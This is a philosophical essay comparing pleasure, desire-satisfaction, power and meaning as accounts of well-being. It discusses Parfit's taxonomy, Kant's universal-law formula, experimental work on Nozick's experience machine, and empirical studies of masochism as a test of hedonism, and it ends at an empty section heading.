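# Pleasure, desire, power and meaning as universal goods, and the choice of values to optimise

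## What a theory of well-being claims, and what it means to universalise one

Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" to mean what is good in itself for a person. They have argued about what it consists in since Plato, and the argument bears on the practical question of what someone should increase for everyone if they could increase only one thing. Pleasure is the oldest answer. Many economists prefer that people get what they want, whatever that is. Power and meaning also have defenders, but they entered the comparison from psychology. A charity choosing between programmes and a government choosing between a new road and a new clinic both have to assume some answer, even if neither states it.

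*The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) notes that every plausible ethical view gives well-being some weight. It is therefore hard to avoid the question of what well-being is by picking a different moral theory. For utilitarians, who think the only moral requirement is to maximise total well-being, nearly everything depends on the answer. To universalise an account of well-being is to claim that it holds for everyone and can ground a single rule for everyone. This is a strong claim, and it is easy to make by accident when moving from what most people want to what everybody ought to have.

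### What "good for" means

The important words in the definition are "good for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Moral goodness is also distinct from well-being. Giving money to a development charity is morally good, and may well be good for the people who receive it, but whether it is also good for the giver is a separate question. Aristotle argued that acting virtuously is always in the virtuous person's own interest, but a definition of well-being shouldn't assume this.

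A theory of well-being is about what is good or bad for a person in itself. Clean water makes people better off and house fires make them worse off, but as Heathwood (2020) explains in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, they do so by causing other events that are good or bad for people more directly. Clean water therefore has instrumental value. A theory of well-being also covers what is bad for people, since a life of unending agony may be worse for the person living it than no life at all. "Happiness" is a poor substitute for "well-being", because people use it for a passing mood, for contentment with one's life, and occasionally for everything good in a life.

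Some philosophers doubt that there is anything for a theory of well-being to describe. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "my own good" makes no sense. If I call pleasure good for me, he thought, I can only mean that the pleasure I get is good, or that my getting it is good, and the "for me" adds nothing. The usual reply is that Moore assumed what he needed to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, and Eden Lin answered it in 2025.

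In 1998 T. M. Scanlon raised a doubt that is more troubling for anyone who wants to universalise a theory of well-being. He accepts that success in one's rational aims and good personal relations make a life better. But a theory of well-being would have to explain what unites such things and how to compare them, and he thinks no such theory is likely to appear, because too much depends on context. Yet people do seem to compare them. Someone offered a well-paid job far from friends and family has to weigh the two somehow. Scanlon could accept that people weigh such goods in their own lives and still doubt that any formula could do it for everyone.

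### The candidates

Most of the literature sorts theories of well-being into the three kinds that Parfit (1984) set out in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one, which hedonists usually take to be the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things are moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include betrayal, deception, the loss of liberty or dignity, and the enjoyment of sadistic pleasure.

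The three theories treat deception differently. Suppose a man's friends secretly despise him but pretend otherwise for forty years. He never finds out, and the pretence never changes how his life feels to him. A hedonist must say it did him no harm. A desire theorist will say it did, provided he wanted real friends and wanted not to be fooled. An objective list theorist who counts deception as a bad will say it harmed him whatever he wanted. Even when the last two agree that he was worse off, they disagree about why. The desire theorist says the deception is bad for him because he doesn't want it, while the list theorist says people want to avoid deception because it is bad for them.

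A theory of well-being should say which things are good for people and what makes them good, and Parfit's scheme mixes these two questions together. If all a person ever wants is pleasant experiences, a hedonist and a desire theorist could agree about everything that is good for her and still disagree about what makes it good. The two theories are also hard to separate if a pleasure is just an experience that the person wants to continue, because hedonism then starts to look like a desire theory restricted to experiences. Even *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which attacks the scheme directly, treats it as the standard one. The scheme is good enough for most purposes, as long as nobody treats its three categories as the only possible ones.

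Power and meaning do not have categories of their own. They entered the comparison through Viktor Frankl, the Viennese psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz and founded logotherapy, a psychotherapy based on the search for meaning. In *The Will to Meaning*, Frankl (1969) contrasted the "will to meaning" with a will to power, which he found in Alfred Adler's psychology, and a will to pleasure, which he found in Sigmund Freud's. He acknowledged that "will to power" was Nietzsche's phrase and that "will to pleasure" was his own name for Freud's pleasure principle. The three-way comparison is therefore to some extent Frankl's own construction, and he made it while arguing for meaning.

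The contest between pleasure, power and meaning is also about what motivates people. According to the textbook chapter *Frankl* (Kelland, 2017), Adler's drive is to overcome inferiority and attain superiority, Freud's is to satisfy instinctual desires, and Frankl's will to meaning is the primary source of a person's motivation. Someone who wants power or meaning to compete with pleasure as an account of well-being must also claim that having it is good in itself for the person who has it. Power or meaning would then fit most naturally on an objective list, perhaps as its only item. Without that claim, a desire theorist can count meaning as one of the many things people want, and a hedonist can count it as something people enjoy.

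A theory that counts meaning as part of well-being needs an extra argument to show that a meaningful life is good for the person living it. Heathwood treats how meaningful a life is as separate from how well it goes for that person, much as moral goodness is separate. Martin Seligman, a leading figure in positive psychology, instead includes meaning in his list of what the field should study, alongside positive emotion, engagement, relationships and accomplishment.

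### Three claims that people run together

Someone who believes in a candidate good, such as pleasure or power, may be claiming that people do seek it, that it is what is good for people, or that people ought to promote it for everyone. For pleasure, each claim has a name. Psychological hedonism is the view that all human action ultimately aims at pleasure or the avoidance of pain. Prudential hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad. "Universal hedonism", a label found in the encyclopedia entry *Hedonism*, sometimes refers to the view that we ought to bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain in the world that we can.

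The major hedonists didn't always separate claims about what motivates people from claims about what is good. Jeremy Bentham opens his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by saying that pain and pleasure determine what people will do and also point out what they ought to do. Epicurus and John Stuart Mill also argued from what people desire to what is good.

A mother may want her children to be happy after she is dead. She won't be there to enjoy their happiness, so it can't be a means to her own pleasure at the time. Expecting it may comfort her now, but that doesn't show that the comfort is what she wants. Cases like hers look like clear counterexamples to psychological hedonism, but they don't count against prudential hedonism. A prudential hedonist can agree that she wants her children's happiness for its own sake and still hold that only the pleasure in her own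 life is good *for her*, because people can want things that don't benefit them.

To get from the claim about motivation to the claim about well-being, a hedonist needs the premise that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for her. But this premise is a desire theory, so a hedonist who relies on it makes desire fundamental and pleasure merely what people happen to desire. Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, rejected the argument more than a century ago, and almost everyone now rejects it, including other hedonists. Arguments for power and meaning also need a further premise. Proof that people crave power, or a survey in which they rank purpose above comfort, would be evidence about what they seek, but not, without that premise, about what is good for them.

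A second gap lies between what is good for people and what anyone ought to promote. A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications without a further moral premise. W. D. Ross asked readers to compare two universes with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first better. If he is right, the total amount of pleasure can't be all that matters in choosing between worlds, even if pleasure is the only thing that is good for the people in them. An egoist, who thinks each person's strongest reason is always to advance their own well-being, can accept prudential hedonism and have no interest in promoting anyone else's pleasure. Someone can also consistently hold a very demanding view of the good life and think that nobody may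 push other people towards it.

### Four questions about universality

"Is X universal?" can therefore mean several things, and the answers can differ for the same X. People usually mean one of four questions.

1. Does everyone seek it? A monk who gives up every office he could have held is some evidence that not everyone seeks control over others.
2. Is it good for everyone? Knowledge may be good in itself for an adult, and it is much less obvious that it is good in itself for a newborn.
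3. Can everyone have more of it at once? A whole class can learn more French, but the whole class can't come top.
4. Does it give everyone one common objective? Both parents of a newborn want more sleep at three in the morning, and this does not give them a common goal.

Observation can do much to settle whether everyone seeks something, but whether it is good for everyone is a philosophical question that remains in dispute. Invariabilists hold that the same theory of well-being is true of every being whose life can go well or badly. Variabilists deny this, and some propose one theory for adults and another for children, or one for humans and another for other animals. Lin argues in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) that the differences between these beings don't support variabilism, even though they make it look like the natural default, and that accepting invariabilism rules out many current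 theories. If Lin is right, a theory can't be defended on the grounds that it works well enough for healthy adult humans.

A theory can be the same for everyone even though what it recommends differs from person to person. A desire theory applies one formula to all, but that formula can recommend opera for one person and an allotment for another. An objective list theory that includes knowledge makes the stronger claim that knowledge is good for both of them. Desire theories make it easier to explain what is good for everyone, but harder to decide what exactly to increase.

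The question about having more at once concerns supply and rivalry. A good can be excellent for each person who gets it, yet people can't all have more of it if one person's share comes out of another's. The question about a common objective is subtler, and a good can pass the other three tests and still fail this one. Suppose everyone seeks pleasure, pleasure is good for everyone, and there is plenty for all. If each person aims at their own pleasure, they have different aims that fit the same description. They share a single objective when each aims at everyone's pleasure, as a utilitarian would have them do, but that requires the moral premise that a theory of well-being doesn't contain.

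### How Kant's test differs

"Universalise" has an older and more famous use in ethics that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gives the formula of universal law: act only on a maxim of which you can "at the same time will that it become a universal law". A maxim is the principle a person is actually acting on.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay, knowing that he can't. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the maxim would make the practice it depends on impossible. The maxim therefore can't be conceived as a universal law without contradiction. The maxim of a comfortable man who decides never to help anybody has a different fault. Kant admits that the human race could survive under that law, but the man can't will it, because he would be giving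 up help that he would want if his luck changed.

The formula tests the principle behind an action, while the four questions are about a good, so their answers can differ in either direction. The borrower's maxim fails even though his aim, getting out of trouble, is one of the most widely shared. Someone who spends her free Sundays collecting stamps acts on a maxim that could be a law for all, though hardly anyone else cares about stamps. The formula most closely resembles the question of whether everyone can have more of a good at once, because both involve imagining everybody doing the same thing. But these two can also give different answers. Only one player can win a chess tournament, so victory is not a good that everyone can have, but there is nothing wrong with a world in which every player tries to win by fair play.

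Kant's formula is also mostly a filter. As a translator's note to the *Groundwork* points out, it can rule out particular maxims but cannot supply a positive goal, except that of helping others, and there it relies on the assumption that every rational being pursues their own happiness. Kant accepts that every human being aims at happiness but denies that a law follows from this. Anyone looking for one thing to increase for everyone will therefore have to examine the candidates themselves, applying the four questions to pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, power and meaning in turn.

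## Pleasure as the only good

Prudential hedonism looks the easiest of the candidates to turn into a measure. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, describes the calculation as subtracting "dolors" (units of pain) from "hedons" (units of pleasure). Pleasure from any source at any time counts, so a hermit who enjoys prayer may be doing very well. This differs from everyday speech, where a hedonist is someone who chases sex and drugs and ignores tomorrow. "Pain" likewise includes boredom, grief and every other unpleasant experience.

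### Two accounts of pleasure

According to felt-quality theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels, while according to attitude theories, it is a pleasure because the person having it likes or wants it.

Common sense favours the view that experiences are pleasant or painful because of how they feel. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble, 2016) points out that people hate headaches because headaches hurt, and it would be odd to say the reverse. The usual objection is that pleasures don't feel alike. Fred Feldman contrasted the drowsy warmth of sunbathing with the cold freshness of a beer on a hot day. Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasantness might be like volume, since we can rank a tinkling bell and a honking horn by loudness even though they sound quite different. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp, 2003) replies that we can hear the loudness the two sounds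 share, but find nothing similar when we compare sunbathing with drinking a beer.

Crisp therefore defends an attitude theory, with two refinements. The desire must be for the experience the person is having now, and not for more of it. Someone can enjoy a whiff of perfume while knowing that another minute of it would make them sick. The desire must also respond to how the experience feels. An artist who finds her work acutely stressful may want the stress because she thinks it valuable, and this doesn't make it a pleasure. (People who seek out pain test this refinement harder than the artist does.)

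Bramble answers Feldman by doubting introspection. He borrows an example from Daniel Haybron, in which a refrigerator has whined for so long that you no longer notice it. When it stops, you realise that you have a headache and that the noise had been spoiling your day. If people can miss that, they can also miss a feeling that all pleasures share. I think this is a fair reply, but it makes pleasure harder to measure, because it also gives us less reason to trust people's reports of how much pleasure they feel. Crisp seems to have come to accept the felt-quality view, since Bramble lists his 2006 book among its defences.

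### The formula and what it needs

The standard formula multiplies the level of pleasure in each stretch of experience by how long the stretch lasts, and adds up the results:

W = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

In the formula W = Σ(h × d), W is well-being, h is the level of pleasure (negative for pain) and d is duration in hours. Suppose Ann has three hours of dinner with friends at +3, followed by an hour of toothache at −4. Her evening comes to 9 − 4 = 5. Ben watches television for four hours at +1, which comes to 4, so Ann had the better evening by this measure. If her toothache was really −6, her evening comes to 3 and Ben had the better one.

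The numbers need a zero point, the level at which an experience is neither better nor worse than no experience. If we have set zero one point too low, both evenings lose four points. Ann's is still better than Ben's, but Ben's television was no better for him than dreamless sleep. The zero matters most when we compare lives of different lengths, because where we set it determines whether extra years near that level make a life better or worse.

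The numbers also need a unit, so that +4 is twice as good as +2 and Ann's +3 means the same as Ben's. Crisp suggests using as the unit one minute of an experience that the person prefers, with some agreed strength, to nothing. He expects collecting repeated reports during the day to work better than asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, because hedonists care about how enjoyable an experience is at the time. But he admits that these reports interrupt the activities people enjoy most and that being pestered is irritating.

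Finally, the formula fixes how intensity trades against duration, so an hour at +4 is worth as much as four hours at +1. In Crisp's best-known example, a soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77 after much success and enjoyment, and the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn averages +5, his life is worth 385, counting in years, and an oyster averaging +0.01 overtakes him after 38,500 years.

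Hedonists who don't want to prefer the oyster's life can't simply add up pleasure. John Stuart Mill avoided this by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, and Crisp defends a version of his view. A reader might say that no amount of cold lemonade could make up for losing her enjoyment of *Pride and Prejudice*. She might explain this by the novel's wit and characters, though only the enjoyment is good for her. But Crisp accepts that if the oyster wanted its own pleasures strongly enough, it would have the better life. Bramble goes further, claiming that a pleasure which adds nothing qualitatively new adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes. The hundredth identical cup of coffee is useful only for what it leads to, such as keeping the drinker going. This avoids preferring the oyster's life, but it is hard to believe about the coffee. It also replaces the total with a rough preference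 for variety.

Adding up happiness also ignores the order in which it comes. In *The Experience Machine* (1974 and 1989), Nozick compares a life of steadily increasing happiness with one of steady decline, where the total is the same. He thinks most people would prefer the life that improves, and would give up some total happiness to get it, but the two lives are equally good if only the sum matters. So anyone looking for a single number to increase has to choose between a simple sum with some strange results and a more believable theory that is much harder to calculate with.

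### The case for hedonism

Bramble thinks the best reason to be a hedonist is the "experience requirement", which says that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what its experiences are like. He argues that if fame could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could do so after she died. But Vincent van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame doesn't make his life any less unfortunate. So, he concludes, fame, success and other supposed goods can benefit people only through their experiences.

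One could reply that the dead can't benefit because they no longer exist. Bramble asks why existing should matter if benefits don't have to reach a person's experience. This is a good question, but I doubt it will persuade anyone who thinks van Gogh's life went a little better because his paintings found an audience after his death. Bramble concedes that a small posthumous benefit is possible, and says only that he can't think of a principled reason why it would always be small. He also assumes that if only experiences matter, only their pleasantness matters. Someone could accept the experience requirement and still think that moments of deep understanding are good for people even when they aren't pleasant.

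The requirement also explains why Bramble insists on felt quality. On an attitude theory, a neutral experience can become a pleasure because the person starts to want it, even if it feels the same as before. Their well-being could then rise without any change in how their life feels to them.

Crisp argues differently, by imagining a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and runs her own life, but enjoys none of it. If her life has no value *to her*, enjoyment is necessary for well-being. It doesn't follow that enjoyment is enough, because a novel might be good for its author only if she enjoys having written it, and still add something beyond the enjoyment. Crisp replies that if the achievement adds something alongside the enjoyment, it should also be able to add something alone, and in the joyless life it seems not to. Someone who thinks that some goods only count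 in combination will not accept this.

Hedonism has other attractions as a single theory for everybody. It applies to any being that can feel. A newborn can't value knowledge or pursue a purpose, but it can be comfortable or in pain, and so can a mouse. Pleasure is also easy to share, because one person's enjoyment need not reduce another's, as when a whole table laughs at a joke.

### The experience machine

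Nozick asked whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. In the 1974 version you surface every two years to choose the next two years, while in the 1989 version you choose once, for life. You wouldn't remember plugging in, and other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay behind. If only experiences matter, plugging in should be the best life available. Nozick expected people to refuse. He thought we want to do things, not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

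People's refusals to enter the experience machine are evidence of what they want, but showing what is good for them requires a further premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is worth caring about. A better explanation of the refusals would undermine the argument.

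Bramble gives a hedonist reason not to plug into Nozick's experience machine. The machine contains nobody who loves you, and he suspects that only someone who really loves you will behave in the ways that give you the full pleasures of love, at least over many years. If so, you would lose pleasure by plugging in. However, Nozick stipulates that the machine can give you the experience of loving and being loved in return. Bramble grants that if it could, plugging in would be best, and says that we can't trust our intuitions about a machine we can't properly imagine.

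### What the experiments found

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because they don't want to leave the life they have, whether or not it is real. He reversed the story. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education retells, a man in sunglasses comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave different groups of 24 students different accounts of life outside the machine. 87 per cent chose to stay when the alternative was a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Among students told only that real life would be nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent stayed.

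If people cared most about reality, far more of them should have left for Monaco. But the reversal replaces one bias with another, since the machine is now the familiar option. The groups were also small, and leaving would have meant losing everyone the students knew.

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), he reports that 66 of 79 first-year students, or 84 per cent, refused Nozick's original machine. He then wrote a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and must now choose one or the other for good. This time 54.5 per cent said he should choose the machine.

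Only part of that shift comes from status quo bias. In the slides for a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) splits the roughly 40-point difference into three steps. Removing distracting features of Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and making neither option the familiar one for another 12. An earlier run with other students also found a 12-point effect for familiarity: 60 per cent chose the machine when neither option was familiar, compared with 48 per cent when one was. So in the experiments that isolate it best, status quo bias explains about 12 of the 84 points of refusal, or about a seventh.

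Some of the other refusals come from people who don't accept the terms of the story. In Weijers's study, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored its stipulations, such as the worry that it might break down. Philosophers are no better at accepting the stipulations, and Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence against the idea that experts are immune to such biases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löhr found failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the lay people who did.

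Hindriks and Douven looked at whether the apparatus itself puts people off. In their 2018 study, 71 per cent refused a short version of the machine. They compared it with an "experience pill" and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, both less artificial and less disruptive than a tank. The comparison helps to separate a dislike of the apparatus from a dislike of unreality. But taking a pill would not clearly show that someone values pleasure over reality, because a pill need not cut them off from the people around them.

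Basil Smith objected to De Brigard that wanting to keep your friends and home is rational and shouldn't count as a bias. Unpublished data in Weijers's slides support Smith. Of 140 American participants recruited online, 42 per cent said they should accept a place in a private experience machine. In a second group of 101, who read that all their family and friends were already in their own machines, 68 per cent said so.

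None of these tests holds pleasure constant, so a participant could value reality and still think Boris's machine offers enough extra pleasure to outweigh it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 participants, 73 chose reality for him. A hedonist should say the choice makes no difference, but only one of the 73 said anything like that. Most said that reality matters in itself.

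Buscicchi thinks equal-happiness cases like this one are unfair because they make it irrational to choose the machine, which he calls the "Freebie Problem". If choosing reality means giving up no happiness, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality is worth something should choose it. I think he is right that Rowland's result can't measure how much people value reality. But according to hedonism, reality is worth nothing in itself, and the reasons participants gave suggest that most of them disagree. De Brigard is unpersuaded, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) he adds risk aversion to the rival explanations. On the evidence so far, the machine is not the decisive refutation of hedonism that many philosophers took it to be. People will give up a good deal of reality for pleasure, and more readily if their friends are gone, but most don't treat reality as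 worthless.

### The paradox of hedonism

Joseph Butler observed in 1726 that people who care about nothing except their own happiness don't become happy. He thought this was because pleasure comes from satisfying desires for other things. Someone who doesn't care about hiking, food or anyone's company has nothing to take pleasure in.

Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, turns this into the following argument against hedonists who also think that only well-being is desirable for its own sake.

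1. Rational people don't desire something for its own sake if they believe it isn't desirable for its own sake.
2. So rational people who believe that only pleasure is desirable for its own sake will desire only pleasure in that way.
3. People who desire only pleasure in that way will miss out on much of it.
4. Other things equal, we should reject a theory of value if rational people who believe it would be kept from the very things it calls desirable.

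Caring about other people's pleasure doesn't solve the problem. If everyone wanted only pleasure, their own and everyone else's, nobody would have the independent desires that pleasure depends on, so nobody would feel any pleasure.

Dietz argues that the problem is even worse for desire theories. Suppose that having their desires satisfied is what is good for people, and that a rational woman believes this and so wants only to have her desires satisfied. She then has no other desire for the world to satisfy. Desire theories face this problem whatever pleasure is, while hedonism faces it only if pleasure depends on desire, as it does on Crisp's account but not on Bramble's.

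Dietz accepts that a desire theorist can avoid the problem by saying that what is good for the woman is the friendship she wants, not the satisfaction of her desire. She can then want the friendship for its own sake. Dietz thinks a hedonist can give a similar reply. Buscicchi goes further and treats the paradox as a practical problem that has no bearing on whether hedonism is true. This seems right to me about the theory, since people who try hard to fall asleep often stay awake, and sleep is still good for them. But the paradox does count against telling everyone to care only about pleasure. Crisp uses it to defend hedonism, since it would explain why we do well to value achievement and understanding for their own sake.

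### Is pleasure universal?

Crisp says that all human beings have always sought pleasure, in their different ways. It is hard to dispute that pleasure is one of the things people seek, but the students who turned down a more pleasant life in the machine are evidence against the stronger claim that people seek nothing else. A psychological hedonist can say that those students were unconsciously avoiding the distress of plugging in, but would need evidence for this.

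Hedonists hold that pleasure is good for everyone, even for people who don't want it. Bramble imagines Testy Tom, a grumpy old man in 1964 who despises the Beatles and is horrified to find himself enjoying one of their songs. He also imagines a retired colonel who has renounced love as weakness, but starts to feel it against his will when his long-lost daughter comes back into his life. Bramble thinks these pleasures are good for both men. Many philosophers disagree because, like Peter Railton, they hold that nothing can be good for a person if he wouldn't find it at all attractive even when rational and well informed. I find Bramble's view of the colonel more convincing than Railton's general principle. But the example supports only the claim that pleasure is *a* good for everyone, which most of hedonism's opponents could accept.

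Everyone can also have more pleasure at the same time, within limits. Nozick imagines that all of humanity could plug into experience machines together, and he sets aside who would service them. Outside the machines, some pleasures depend on scarce goods, such as concert tickets, or on beating everyone else, so not everyone can have them at once.

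## Masochism: what people who seek pain show about hedonism

Hedonists hold that pain is bad for everyone, and masochists look like an exception. The objection goes like this.

1. According to prudential hedonism, pain is bad in itself for whoever feels it.
2. Masochists seek pain for its own sake.
3. If people seek something for its own sake, it isn't bad in itself for them.
4. So pain isn't bad in itself for everyone, and prudential hedonism is false.

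Hedonists use "pain" to mean unpleasantness, not a bodily sensation such as the sting of a slap, so someone who simply enjoys a sting is no more of a problem for them than someone who enjoys bitter coffee. Masochists threaten hedonism only if they want experiences that are unpleasant to them. Even then, prudential hedonists would reject step 3, because it is a form of desire theory. Psychological hedonism is more vulnerable, because anyone who wants an unpleasant experience for its own sake is a counterexample to it.

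Many people enjoy some kinds of pain. Klein (2014), in *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure*, lists wiggling a loose tooth, eating very hot chilies, running marathons, deep-tissue massage and brooding over an insult, alongside whipping. The psychologist Paul Rozin called the milder cases "benign masochism". PsyPost's *The paradox of pleasure in pain* defines this as finding pleasure in experiences that at first seem unpleasant or threatening, such as films that make us cry. Klein notes that even people who call themselves masochists typically enjoy only very specific kinds of pain in very specific circumstances.

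### Is pain pleasant only in a chosen setting?

Kamping, Andoh and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of pain in masochists*, found that masochists feel less pain in a masochistic setting. They compared 16 masochists with 16 controls, using a laser on the back of the hand that feels like a pinprick. They set the laser to a strength that each person had rated 3 or 4 out of 10 for pain. The participants then received the pinpricks in a brain scanner, sometimes while looking at pictures.

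Without pictures, the masochists rated the pain at 2.4 and its unpleasantness at 2.2, while the controls rated them at 3.0 and 2.7. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the groups' ratings didn't differ significantly with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures either. But when the pictures showed masochistic scenes, the masochists reported less pain and less unpleasantness than the controls, by 0.72 and 0.82 standard deviations. These differences are fairly large, but the groups were small. The results suggest that masochists feel pain much as other people do, except in settings they like. However, Kamping and colleagues asked how unpleasant the pinpricks were but not how pleasant, so a masochist who enjoyed them had no way to report it.

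Another laser experiment did measure pleasure, and its results suggest the opposite. In *Differential Effects of Painful and Non-Painful Stimulation on Tactile Processing*, Pollok, Krause and colleagues (2010) seated participants in a shielded room, with no pictures or erotic setting. On a scale from −10 (extremely unpleasant) to +10 (highly pleasant), masochists rated the laser +4.5 on average and controls rated it −1.5. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how painful they found it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that masochists enjoy pain only in a setting they have chosen.

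The result is based on nine masochists, since a tenth had unusable data, and they gave their ratings once, at the end. Most came from internet boards, and they presumably knew why the researchers wanted them. The setting may also have been more masochistic than the researchers intended, since a stranger was hurting the participants with a laser in an experiment about masochism.

Defrin and colleagues asked 17 people who regularly took part in masochistic sessions and 17 controls about pain in everyday life. According to the summary in *Gaining the Upper Hand?* (Vetterlein, Kirrinnis and colleagues, 2026), the masochists found everyday pain about as unpleasant as the controls did but got more pleasure from it. If so, Kamping's and Pollok's findings may be compatible, because Kamping's masochists could have found the plain pinpricks mildly unpleasant, as the controls did, and also enjoyed them.

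Masochists may have higher pain thresholds than other people, meaning that it takes more force before something starts to hurt them, but this wouldn't explain why they like it once it does. Defrin's and Pollok's masochists had higher thresholds than their controls, but Kamping's did not. *Beyond pain* (Wuyts, De Neef and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 dominant and 33 submissive participants in BDSM (bondage and discipline, dominance and submission, and sadism and masochism). *People who partake in BDSM have higher pain thresholds* (Ellwood, 2021) reports that a team led by Wuyts found higher thresholds among practitioners, with some evidence that submissives' thresholds rose further after a session.

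### What the surveys add

Chronic pain is a useful comparison because people don't choose it. Vetterlein and colleagues surveyed 617 people online, 242 of whom said they had a sadomasochistic preference. They matched 214 people with the preference to 214 without it by age and sex. In the matched groups, 47.2 per cent of those with the preference reported chronic pain, compared with 29.4 per cent of those without it. The gap was widest among men, at 40.9 per cent of those with the preference and 13.0 per cent of those without it.

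People with the preference also found pain much more fascinating and pleasurable, averaging 3.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.9 for the others. They were more likely to see pain as a challenge but no more likely to see it as a punishment, which is some evidence against the idea that masochists hurt themselves because they think they deserve it. Chronic pain was associated with more helplessness in both groups, with no sign that the preference changed this.

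Forer and Westlake (2025), in *Pain for pain*, surveyed 525 BDSM practitioners, of whom 41.9 per cent reported chronic pain. Among those who answered further questions about it, 63.9 per cent said that BDSM often or regularly gave them an endorphin rush, and 34.7 per cent said that it often or regularly gave them pain relief. Some practitioners may therefore use pain they control to escape pain they don't, as a hedonist would expect. But neither survey followed people over time, so neither can show whether chronic pain leads to sadomasochism, sadomasochism leads to chronic pain, or something else leads to both.

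Both samples are also self-selected. Someone who tried being whipped and hated it is unlikely to be on a BDSM website when researchers recruit there, so the surveys can't show how most people would respond to the same treatment. Forer and Westlake had no control group, and only 18.7 per cent of their respondents identified as masochists, so most of their evidence is about BDSM in general. Vetterlein and colleagues' claim to have ruled out earlier sampling biases seems too strong, because they recruited mainly through a university and found many of the people with the preference through a dating platform with a large BDSM community. Matching by age and sex doesn't remove the other differences between students and people on a dating site.

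### Why would anyone enjoy pain?

The simplest explanation is that people accept pain to get a later pleasure. Bastian et al. argue in *The Positive Consequences of Pain* that pain can make what follows more enjoyable by contrast. Vetterlein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had just taken a hand out of ice water enjoyed a chocolate biscuit more than people who had used room-temperature water. Endorphins could work similarly, since the pain causes a mild euphoria that is distinct from the pain itself.

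A hedonist can easily explain why people put up with pain for some benefit, as many people who get tattoos probably do. But Klein points out that such people would usually be happy to get the benefit without the pain, while many masochists would not. Some pay sex workers extra to whip them, and Klein eats hot chilies alone because he likes the burn.

Another possibility is that masochists feel pain without finding it unpleasant. R. M. Hare gave the example of drawing a needle gently across the skin, which most people can feel as pain without disliking it. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia also report pains that don't bother them. Kamping and colleagues' brain scans offer some support for this explanation of masochism. When masochists saw masochistic pictures, their brains responded to the laser more in areas that process the sensation of pain than in areas that process its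 unpleasantness. However, their ratings of the pain itself fell almost as much as their ratings of its unpleasantness, so the pictures seem to have dulled the whole experience instead of removing only the unpleasantness.

In *The importance of context* (Leknes, Berna and colleagues, 2013), 16 healthy volunteers disliked moderate pain when it was the worst outcome available, but rated the same pain as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain. They were relieved that the pain wasn't worse, which is different from wanting to be hurt. Klein makes a similar point with a patient who wakes from surgery and is delighted to feel pain in his leg, because it means the surgeons didn't amputate. The patient is pleased *that* he is in pain but doesn't enjoy how it feels.

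Klein himself thinks a sensation can be painful and pleasant at once. He distinguishes a bodily sensation, its painfulness, and the pleasure someone takes in that painfulness. The pleasure comes when the pain is close to the most the person can bear. Children push a loose tooth until the pain is almost too much, back off, and push again. Klein says marathon runners report this kind of pleasure and casual basketball players don't, because only the runners get near their limits. Pain near the limit can also be simply horrible, so being near it isn't enough to make pain pleasant. Klein suggests that people enjoy it for different reasons, including novelty, pride in their self-control, trust in the person hurting them, and the feeling that they are learning to bear more.

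Klein argues persuasively that people can enjoy the hurt itself, but less persuasively that the pain has to be nearly unbearable. His evidence comes mainly from personal accounts and a BDSM manual. But the masochists in Pollok's study rated the laser at only 3.1 out of 10 for pain and still found it clearly pleasant. Either some masochistic pleasure comes from much milder pain than Klein thinks, or they were enjoying something else about the experiment.

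### Mitchell's argument against desire accounts

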